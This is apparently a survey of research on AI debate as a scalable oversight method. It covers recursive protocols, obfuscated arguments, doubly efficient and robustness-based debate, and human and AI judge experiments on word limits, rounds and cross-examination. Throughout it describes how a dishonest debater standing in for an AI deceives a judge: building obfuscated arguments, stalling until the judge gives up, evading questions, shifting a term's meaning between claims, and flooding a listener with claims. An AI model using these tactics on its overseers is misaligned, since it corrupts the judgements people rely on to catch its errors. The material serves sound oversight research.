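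Some arguments seem to be a single chain, such as a calculation in which each step uses the one before. Irving and colleagues shorten these by halving. Suppose Alice claims that a calculation of 1,024 steps gives a certain result, and Bob disagrees:

1. Alice states the result after step 512.
2. Bob says which half contains an error.
3. Alice states the result at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and so on.

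Each round halves the disputed part of the 1,024-step calculation, so after ten rounds a single step remains, which the judge checks. If each round takes 30 words, the debate takes 300. Writing out the whole calculation at 20 words a step would take 20,480.

Irving and colleagues apply this recursion to counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She then has to say how many are below 512 (there are 97) and how many are from 512 to 1,023 (there are 75). Her two figures must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. After ten such rounds, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number.

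A limit on rounds can prevent this. Three rounds of halving only reduce 1,024 steps to 128. Alice could instead finish in two rounds by dividing the argument into 32 parts each time (32 × 32 = 1,024), but fewer rounds require more words per round, because she would have to state 31 intermediate results in each.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, gives a general form of this result. Irving and colleagues model the judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Such a judge can answer the class of questions called P alone. If an AI system proposes a solution for the judge to check, the judge can handle a larger class, NP. Adding a second system that may object to the solution extends the range again, and so does each further turn. If the number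 of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The judge can have far less work than the debaters. A calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ sequential steps would take longer than the age of the universe on any existing computer, but halving the disputed part a hundred times leaves the judge only one step to check. However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob can win the debate about primes only if he knows which of Alice's figures is false, which is easy to work out for numbers below 1,024 but infeasible for numbers with a hundred digits. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as an analogy and don't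 expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Simple falsehoods and impatient judges

Recursion also answers some objections about judges who know little. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn published a list of doubts about debate, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. Hobbhahn argued that a simple falsehood can be easier to explain than a complicated truth, so a debater who wants to win would choose the falsehood. For example, "Rent control solves the housing crisis" is one sentence, but seeing why it might be false requires some knowledge of economics.

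Shah answered that the opponent doesn't have to teach the judge economics and can instead point out one false consequence of the simple story. The first debater can then deny that the consequence follows, claim that it is true, admit that the story was too simple but argue that the answer is still right, or concede.

Hobbhahn and Shah also discussed how to convince someone from 1800 that you had played the video game Fortnite that day. Hobbhahn thought you would need to explain electricity, computers and the internet. Shah replied that the debate would narrow to something the person could check, such as whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly. The person would never learn how a computer works, only that a determined opponent had failed to find a weak point.

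Hobbhahn then objected that when a claim has several necessary parts, the defender has to establish all of them, while the opponent has to defeat only one. Shah answered that the opponent gets a single attempt, so it should choose the part it thinks weakest. If it loses there, it can't move on to another.

Hobbhahn accepted most of this, including that a refuter can keep pointing out flaws without presenting a whole alternative theory at once, but still worried about a case where accepted physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater can argue from physics the judge already believes, while the honest one must first undermine it. If the judge stops early, the dishonest debater wins. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward deception in this case, and both concluded that debate's success depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

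Shah seems right that pointing out a flaw usually takes less effort than explaining the truth. But this also helps dishonest debaters, because a true theory may have results that look like exceptions, and a judge who doesn't know the theory can't easily tell an apparent flaw from a real one. A later commenter added that the judge has to understand the terms in the disputed claim, and some mathematical concepts take a long time to explain to someone who doesn't know the concepts they build on.

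*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, describes several ways in which stopping a debate early can produce a wrong verdict. Sometimes one side needs more complex arguments than the other, and in the worst case a debate needs as many rounds as there are relevant facts. A judge may also be very confident after every turn but side each time with whoever spoke last, so the number of rounds determines the winner. A dishonest debater can also stall until the judge "runs out of patience" and goes with a first impression.

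Irving and colleagues would end a debate only when a debater resigns, even if the judge already feels sure. This protects an honest debater who needs more time, but it lets a dishonest one keep stalling, so in practice someone has to set a limit.

### Obfuscated arguments

All of these replies depend on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that honest debaters often did not know this when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

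Suppose such an argument has 1,024 steps and exactly one is false. The honest debater can tell only that each step has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. Halving no longer works, because the honest debater has to guess which half to attack. It has a 50% chance of guessing right in each round, so its chance of reaching the false step after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024, the same as if it had picked a step at random. Someone would have to check 922 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the error.

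The judge can't simply reject arguments like this, because an honest argument may look the same. An honest argument might have 1,024 correct steps and face a dishonest opponent who insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound, the other says it has an error but can't find it, and nearly every step the judge checks is right.

Obfuscated arguments also take little work to make. Barnes and Christiano show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the first is false. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which to attack. The dishonest debater can split each assertion in the same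 way, and after ten splits it has 1,024 assertions, one of which is false. In a recursive debate it has to write out only the branch under attack, which takes about twenty short assertions. Lying therefore takes little work again, but now the honest debater lacks the computing power to refute the lie, rather than the words.

The same problem arises with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, although simple tests show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater who says it has no prime factors can pick a number X and claim that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, so failing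 to find the error proves little.

The physics debates worried the researchers more. In one honest argument they mapped out, less than half of it already contained around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim. The researchers thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

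The honest debater could reply that the opponent's argument is built in a suspicious way, which works if the debater can explain why. But an expert may only have a feeling, from solving many similar problems, that the approach is bad, and that is hard to prove to a judge. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they didn't systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

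They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search or still holds up with a few errors in it. Protocols that try to avoid the problem mostly rely on one of these conditions. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs before it could support a case that an AI system is safe.

### Arguments short enough to search

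Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, ensure that the honest debater can find the error by making the whole argument available. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her reasoning.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one human judgement.

If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can go through the steps one at a time, predict how a human would judge each, and stop at the error. He needs only slightly more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge need to do only a modest amount of work.

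The protocol only works if someone can write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. The human doesn't have to check every step, but the protocol still can't handle the astronomically long calculations that the PSPACE theorem covers.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about this research, explains why that is a serious restriction. An AI system may solve a problem in a few steps by using shortcuts it learned in training, and a version that humans can follow may be far longer. Suppose the system needs 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 that humans can check. The full argument then has a million steps. If Bob can identify which of the original steps he disputes, only that one has to be expanded, and 2,000 steps are enough. But he may know that one of the original 1,000 is wrong without knowing which, and then the argument is obfuscated again.

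Human judgements also vary from person to person, and a second version of the protocol allows for this. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to her prediction.

The number of judgements this takes grows with *K*², where *K* measures how strongly the final answer depends on small shifts in the individual judgements. It doesn't grow with the length of the argument, provided that *K* doesn't. But with the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step would need about 20 million judgements even if *K* were 1. A practical version could probably use far fewer, since proofs like this often use larger constants than necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that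 a small number would be enough.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) presents doubly efficient protocols for similar problems that need only one AI system and no opponent.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses robustness instead. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of catching her.

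If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he can show that it is.

The same method works when each paper's reliability depends on further evidence. With three such levels and a one in four chance of success at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in a single debate, and repeating the debate about 300 times would give him a 99% chance. If every level had 99 parts, a complete check would involve about 970,000 claims. Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol in which debaters attach probabilities to claims, relies on a similar requirement.

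Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, where debaters can ask for judgements but can't exploit any structure in how people make them. If a claim's best available argument splits into two necessary halves at each of ten levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 judgements, as in the blind search above. Better rules alone therefore can't remove the work of refuting a fragile argument.

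Under this protocol, Alice may lose even when she is right. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, she has no acceptable argument for it. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that is both fragile and dependent on fuzzy judgements. That is reasonable for weighing published studies, but harder to accept for a long deduction in which every step is necessary, unless a computer can check the steps.

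### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study the judge's workload separately from the length of the debate. They define "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of a correct verdict when the honest debater plays well.

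Their main method resembles the simplest doubly efficient protocol. Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of an error. The judge reads the location, Alice's result for that step, and the two earlier values it depends on. In a calculation of 1,024 steps, the location takes 10 bits and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads 13 bits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one bit, so the total for about a million steps is 23.

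They prove that debate can settle essentially any PSPACE problem with a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For a question a million bits long, they put the number at around 20, leaving out a multiplying factor that depends on the problem. If checking the debate takes a number of steps equal to the cube of the question's length, for example, the formula gives about 63. Both numbers are tiny compared with a million, but the number of bits needed can't fall much below 20 if the answer depends on every bit of the question.

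This suggests that a tight word limit may be a poor way to save the judge's time. A long transcript takes little of the judge's time if the honest debater can point to the one line that matters, and a short transcript may leave that line out. This works only if the judge ignores the rest, and some AI judges favour length for its own sake, as in the training runs by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues.

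Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Deciding whether a study has a serious flaw produces one bit but might take an expert all afternoon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so their result doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. They leave open whether the judge's workload stays this small when the debaters have realistic limits or when the judge is a language model. They also leave open whether debates between real models behave this way.

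## Experiments on length, rounds and speed

Experimenters have run many debates between people and between language models, but few of their results show how limits on length, rounds or time affect judges. Showing this requires running the same kind of debate under at least two limits, and most studies have used only one. A study with one limit can show whether debates of that size help a judge, but not whether the size is the reason.

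### Short arguments about a long story

Two early studies used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 professional writers to argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters (roughly 85 words) and came with one to three quotations from the story. The writers worked independently, so neither side answered the other.

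The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds to look at the story, the quotations and the arguments, which is enough time to search a story of that length but not to read it. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and quotations but no arguments, or with the story alone.

The quotations helped judges, but adding arguments to them didn't help further. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

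Lack of time seems an unlikely explanation, since half of the judges who saw arguments finished within 57 seconds, and people who spent longer on average were no more accurate. The pay may have encouraged judges to hurry whatever the limit was, because they earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for a correct answer. Distrust may also have played a part. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some of them after finding them misleading. These 21 were about as accurate as the judges who used the arguments.

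The writers in the first study had not rebutted each other, so a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), had new writers rebut the existing arguments. The researchers chose the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot and allowed five minutes for each judgement. The judges answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, and they could abstain.

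Judges who saw arguments gave the right answer 72.8% of the time after the first round and 72.2% after the second, compared with 74.8% at both points without arguments. These differences were not statistically significant. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, up from 60%. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, with or without arguments, and abstentions rose to between 20% and 26%.

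Judges did no better with a rebuttal and five more minutes to consider it, and poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. On a sample of four stories, the researchers' average ratings for the arguments and counter-arguments were all above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they attacked.

### Longer debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used harder questions from the same collection and got a better result than the earlier studies. Judges were ten points more accurate after human debates than after human consultancies. The sessions averaged about 1,000 words. Their length is an obvious possible explanation for the better result, but a lot else had changed too.

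| | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments from each side | One, up to 500 characters | An argument and a counter-argument | 750 characters a round until the judge stops |
| What the judge sees of the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgement | Only what the debaters quote |
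| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive university debaters |
| Comparison | Story and quotations without arguments | Story and quotations without arguments | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate and in the comparison (%) | 71.7, 73.3 (about half the questions) | 72.2, 74.8 | 84, 74 |

The judge's access to the story is probably the most important of these differences. In the two earlier studies, the judge already had the story and some well-chosen quotations, so the arguments had to add something to these to help. Judges in the later study relied on the debaters for all their information about the story. They began 91% of the debates with a credence between 45% and 55%, and they saw only 3.5% of the story in the average human debate.

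Michael and colleagues did not test quotations without arguments, the most successful condition in the single-turn study, so some of the judges' 84% accuracy may have come from the quotations. The amount of quoted text can't be the whole explanation, because human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, and their judges were less accurate. But a consultant picks quotations that favour one answer, and a balanced set without arguments might have worked as well as a debate.

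Under the same limits, the result changed when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4 didn't use the space well, and a generous word limit doesn't help judges if debaters fill it with things the judges have already read. The two sides together could quote 500 characters per round but averaged only 127 characters of new quotation, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations.

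Some of the errors in human debates suggest that judges stopped too soon. In 25% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could reply. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round in both situations.

This is a sensible rule, but there is little evidence for it. Judges were wrong in only about 25 of the 154 human debates, so 25% of the errors is around six debates. Judges also chose when to stop, and they presumably stopped early when the answer looked obvious, so short debates will tend to be about questions that are easy or only seem easy. A fair test would assign the number of rounds at random.

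### Three turns of 100 words

In their 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues tried to hold people's attention by limiting each debater to three turns of at most 100 words, so a debate had at most 600 words. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued over pairs of statements about science and technology. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned the flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unviable.

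This study had no hidden source text and no system for verifying quotations. The judges were not experts and were instructed not to look anything up, so they had to decide mainly from their own knowledge and what the debaters said.

The study analysed 507 people across five conditions, and 92 of them judged an ordinary debate alone. Before reading it, 38 of the 92 chose the true statement (41.3%), and afterwards 53 did (57.6%). Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

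Another 80 people questioned a consultant for the same number of rounds. Their accuracy fell slightly, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Thirty-four of them switched answers, 18 from right to wrong.

The debate judges' starting accuracy was low partly because of the study's design. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues then randomly removed participants from the larger group where necessary, to keep the numbers holding the true and false beliefs about equal. Holding the false general belief made the false specific statement more attractive, so the 41.3% figure doesn't measure how much the public knows about these topics.

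Balancing the sample this way let the researchers see whether debate corrects mistaken people or misleads those who start out right. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 debate judges with the false general belief, and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 with the true one. The first group improved more but was still wrong more than half the time. Neither change was statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests.

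Low initial accuracy also makes improvement easier, because there are more wrong answers to change than right ones. Of the 92 judges, 54 were wrong at first. If 23 judges picked at random had switched, about 13 or 14 of them would have gone from wrong to right. The actual number was 19, so the debates seem to have pushed people toward the truth, but part of the 16-point gain would probably have appeared even with random switching.

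The rise in accuracy was significant, but the final 57.6% is still compatible with guessing, because with 92 judges the margin of error is about ten points either way. A separate group of 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was also not significantly better than chance.

#### Confident judges and groups of judges

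If judges' most confident verdicts are reliable, a developer may be able to use only those and discard the rest. Carro and colleagues tested this by pooling the ordinary debate judges with people who had read a debate before discussing it. Overall, 61.3% of the verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75.0% of those given with at least 85.

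The stricter threshold kept only 27.6% of the verdicts, and people who were at least 85% sure were wrong a quarter of the time. Confidence is therefore useful for sorting verdicts, but it overstates how often they are right. The filter may also select the easier questions, which would leave a developer with few verdicts on the hard ones, where outside help is most needed.

Combining several people's verdicts gave the highest accuracy. After the experiment, the researchers sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three, where all three had read a debate on the same claim. The majority view was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

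Most of the advantage over single judges is what simple arithmetic predicts. In the three conditions that supplied the voters, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*),

which is about 63% when *p* is 0.59. The observed 62.5% fits this well. Weighting by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47, too small a difference to show that weighting is better than counting heads.

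Group discussion didn't make judges more accurate. In one condition, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although they became more confident. Independent votes are also easier to collect, because the judges don't have to be available at the same time.

#### AI judges in the same debates

The results for AI judges depended heavily on the model. Without special instructions, most of the commercial models already chose the true statement around 85% to 93% of the time, so a debate had few errors left to correct. GPT-5.2 was the only one to improve significantly. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

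To imitate the mixed beliefs of the human sample, Carro and colleagues also instructed half of the AI judges to start from the false general belief. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but it made no significant difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Panels of three or seven models didn't benefit significantly from voting. These tests are harder to interpret than the human ones, because a model may keep the false belief either because the debate was unconvincing or because it was instructed to hold that belief.

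All the debates in this study had the same word limit, so the results can't show whether 50 words a turn would have been enough, or whether 500 would have raised the judges' accuracy further above chance.

### Changing the reading time or the number of turns

Parrish and colleagues varied the reading time in a pilot for their single-turn study. Judges had 60 seconds in the first round of data collection. After several complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions in the second round. In the third round, half of the questions had a limit of 90 seconds and half had a limit of 120.

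Giving judges more time made almost no difference to their accuracy. Accuracy rose very slightly between 60 and 90 seconds, then generally fell slightly between 90 and 120. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the story and no arguments, which suggests that judges who did see arguments weren't failing for lack of reading time.

The pilot covered only a narrow range of time limits, though. At an ordinary pace of 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes to read, so even the longest limit, two minutes, gave judges only a tenth of the time they needed to read it. Judges may do no better with two minutes than with one because both are far too short. The pilot also didn't test debates with rebuttals, where the judge has to follow an exchange as well as look up quotations.

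In 2024, Kenton and colleagues varied the number of turns in debates judged by AI models. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, which covered reading, mathematics, coding, logic, science and images. Cutting debates or consultancies from three turns to one had no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. Having the debaters speak one after the other instead of at the same time had no significant effect either.

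The judge's access to information mattered much more. On the reading tasks, every AI judge did best when it received the text and answered alone. When the text was hidden, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than alone. On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.

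Verdicts also depended on who chose which side to defend. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have given itself. Kenton and colleagues found that judges rejected more wrong answers in open debate than in open consultancy, but also more right ones. On the reading tasks, the model's own answer was right 88% of the time, so judges were less accurate overall with open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both formats, and weaker judges did worse with open debate.

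The researchers reused debates with assigned sides and selected the debater whose side matched the model's own answer, so this was not a test of completely free choice. The opponent still had to defend the other answer, even when the model would have agreed with the first debater. The researchers suggest that future experiments let both debaters choose their answers, even if they choose the same one.

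Extra turns may still be useful. Debaters need many rounds to repeatedly halve a long argument, but this only helps if they keep narrowing the dispute, which Kenton and colleagues had not trained their models to do. They note that trained models might learn to use later turns to attack what the opponent said earlier. But in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two, even though the debaters were trained. Many reading questions may also depend on a passage that a debater can quote in its opening statement, leaving little for later turns to add.

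AI judges are a poor guide to human reading limits. A model can process three turns as easily as one, while a person may get tired, skim or forget the opening argument. Extra turns that don't help a model could help a person catch a point they missed, or could make them stop paying attention.

### Changing message length and speed

The clearest effect of a limit on people comes from an experiment on persuasion, not debate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a UK policy by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. They rated their agreement with a stance on the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes.

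The strongest human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Their messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to write. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second, and it shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two ways to close the gap. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their earlier conversations. They also tested a version of the AI that aimed for 51 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before replying.

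The unrestricted AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than the coached debaters. Restricting the AI's message length and speed removed this advantage, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Because the restriction changed length and speed together, we can't tell from this experiment which of them mattered. Shorter messages leave room for fewer claims, and slower ones give the reader more time to think of objections.

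The researchers favour the number of claims as an explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinions. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. People also had little sense of which claims were false, as the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

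These figures also suggest that a word limit cuts the amount of text more than the number of claims. Average message length times average number of turns gives roughly 1,900 words per conversation for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one. The restricted AI wrote less than a fifth as much but made about a third as many claims. A debater under a tight limit could likewise keep the assertions and drop the explanations, leaving the judge with less to check the claims against.

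This is only indirect evidence about debate, because nobody argued the other side. The participants could object, but they had no expert to point out a false claim or supply a missing fact. This resembles consultancy, where a persuader who can produce more claims has a clear advantage. In a debate, the opponent can say just as much, so a shorter limit would weaken both the dishonest debater's stream of claims and the honest debater's rebuttals. The experiment doesn't show which it would weaken more.

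The experiment also measured attitudes, not correct answers. Someone who moved ten points toward a policy counted as more persuaded whether or not the policy was wise. Participants were not rewarded for being right or asked to act as judges. Someone asked to find the error in an argument might read 294 words quite differently from someone having a conversation.

A little evidence suggests that longer arguments are also more persuasive when judges see both sides. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and 4.2 points more likely for each extra quotation. Arguments for right answers were not significantly longer or shorter than those for wrong ones, so judges could not use length to identify the right answer. The effect is small, but the 500-character limit left little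 room for a larger one. It is also only a correlation, since the writers chose how much to write and longer arguments may have been better in other ways.

None of these experiments changed the word limit alone while people judged a debate, and only the pilot with limits of one to two minutes changed the reading time alone. A proper experiment would give the same questions and debaters two or more word limits, combine each with a short and a long reading time, and assign judges at random. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% accuracy, it would need about 1,100 verdicts under each word limit. Michael and colleagues collected 154 human debates between February and August 2023. But AI debaters make arguments much cheaper to produce, and Hackenburg and colleagues gathered 18,978 conversations across their four experiments, so a study of the necessary size is feasible.

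## Rules for turn order, questioning and concession

Debaters can refuse to answer a question even when they have plenty of room to do so. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem at OpenAI in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles and changed the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge.

The puzzles came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and then melts into exactly that much water.)

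The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Testing for a small improvement over a baseline would have taken many more debates, and it wouldn't have shown the clear, systematic advantage for honesty they were looking for.

### Free debate and evasion

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters (about 60 words) at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments or only a single explanation. But the workers tended to rush, so the team switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. That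 was six times the target, so lack of time can't have been the main problem.

Dishonest debaters often got away with evading questions. They could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or say it was too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question to change the subject. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides drifted into repeating their best points.

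Dishonest debaters could also win by choosing a framework for breaking the problem down that led to the wrong answer, even though every claim within it might be true. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this framework than when they presented their own. The team therefore wanted both debaters to write at the same time, each making a case and attacking the other's.

### Rounds of 250 characters

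To stop the evasion, the team made the debaters narrow their dispute to one claim at a time, using the recursion that Irving and colleagues had proposed. By the end of 2019, a round worked like this:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It contains a main claim and two to four supporting claims, in at most 250 characters altogether.
2. Both list their objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
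3. Each debater cedes or challenges every objection it has received. A ceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, a debater agrees to stake the whole debate on it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the debate.

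The team hadn't decided who should choose the objection in step 4. It let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under bad conditions.

Short rounds suit a judge who has ten minutes. The arguments and objections in one round total at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, so a judge reading 250 words a minute could read ten rounds in about seven minutes. But a 250-character limit allows about 40 words, which leaves a debater little room to define a term.

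### One phrase with two meanings

In one debate, an iceberg with a bubble of air inside it floated in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that the water would spill over when the air escaped. The argument had two parts:

- When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases.
- If its displacement increases, the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kilograms. It must displace 90 litres of water to float, so 90 litres of the iceberg lie below the surface. At first, 70 of these are ice and 20 are air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the surface. "The iceberg's displacement" could then mean either of two things:

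| Meaning | Before (litres) | After (litres) | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 70 | 90 | Yes | No, the ice only replaces the air |
| The ice and the air together | 90 | 90 | No | Yes |

Each part of the argument is true under one meaning, but no single meaning makes both parts true. The dishonest debater can claim to have meant the ice alone if the honest debater attacks the first part, or the ice and the air if the honest debater attacks the second. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

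The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but Barnes and colleagues found that this sort of reply didn't work reliably. One explanation they suggest takes about 220 of the 250 characters allowed. Judges can't simply rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because honest debaters are also ambiguous when they have so little space. A longer limit might be enough for the iceberg example, but the researchers expected the problem to get much worse with concepts the judge doesn't already know.

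In their 2026 experiment with human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by requiring each debater's arguments to fit a general position fixed in advance. In the debate on supersonic passenger flights, for example, the debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. Without this rule, the debaters might have described the same facts in different words. The rule works if the experimenter knows beforehand where the underlying disagreement lies. In the iceberg debate, someone would have had to foresee that "displacement" needed a definition.

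### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues solved the iceberg problem with a form of cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing a particular claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the questioner will attack, so it can't pick the more convenient meaning of its claim. The question and answer are each limited to 200 characters. The judge doesn't see the exchange or spend time on it unless a debater quotes it.

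In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" refers to the ice and the air or to the ice alone, and chooses what to attack after seeing the answer:

- If the copy answers "the ice alone", the honest debater attacks the second part. More ice below the surface doesn't mean that the total has increased.
- If the copy answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the first part. The air escaped instead of sinking, so the total is the same as before.
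- If the copy avoids the question, the honest debater rephrases it and can eventually show the judge the evasive answers.

If the dishonest debater later gives the phrase its other meaning, the honest one can quote the earlier answer to expose the contradiction.

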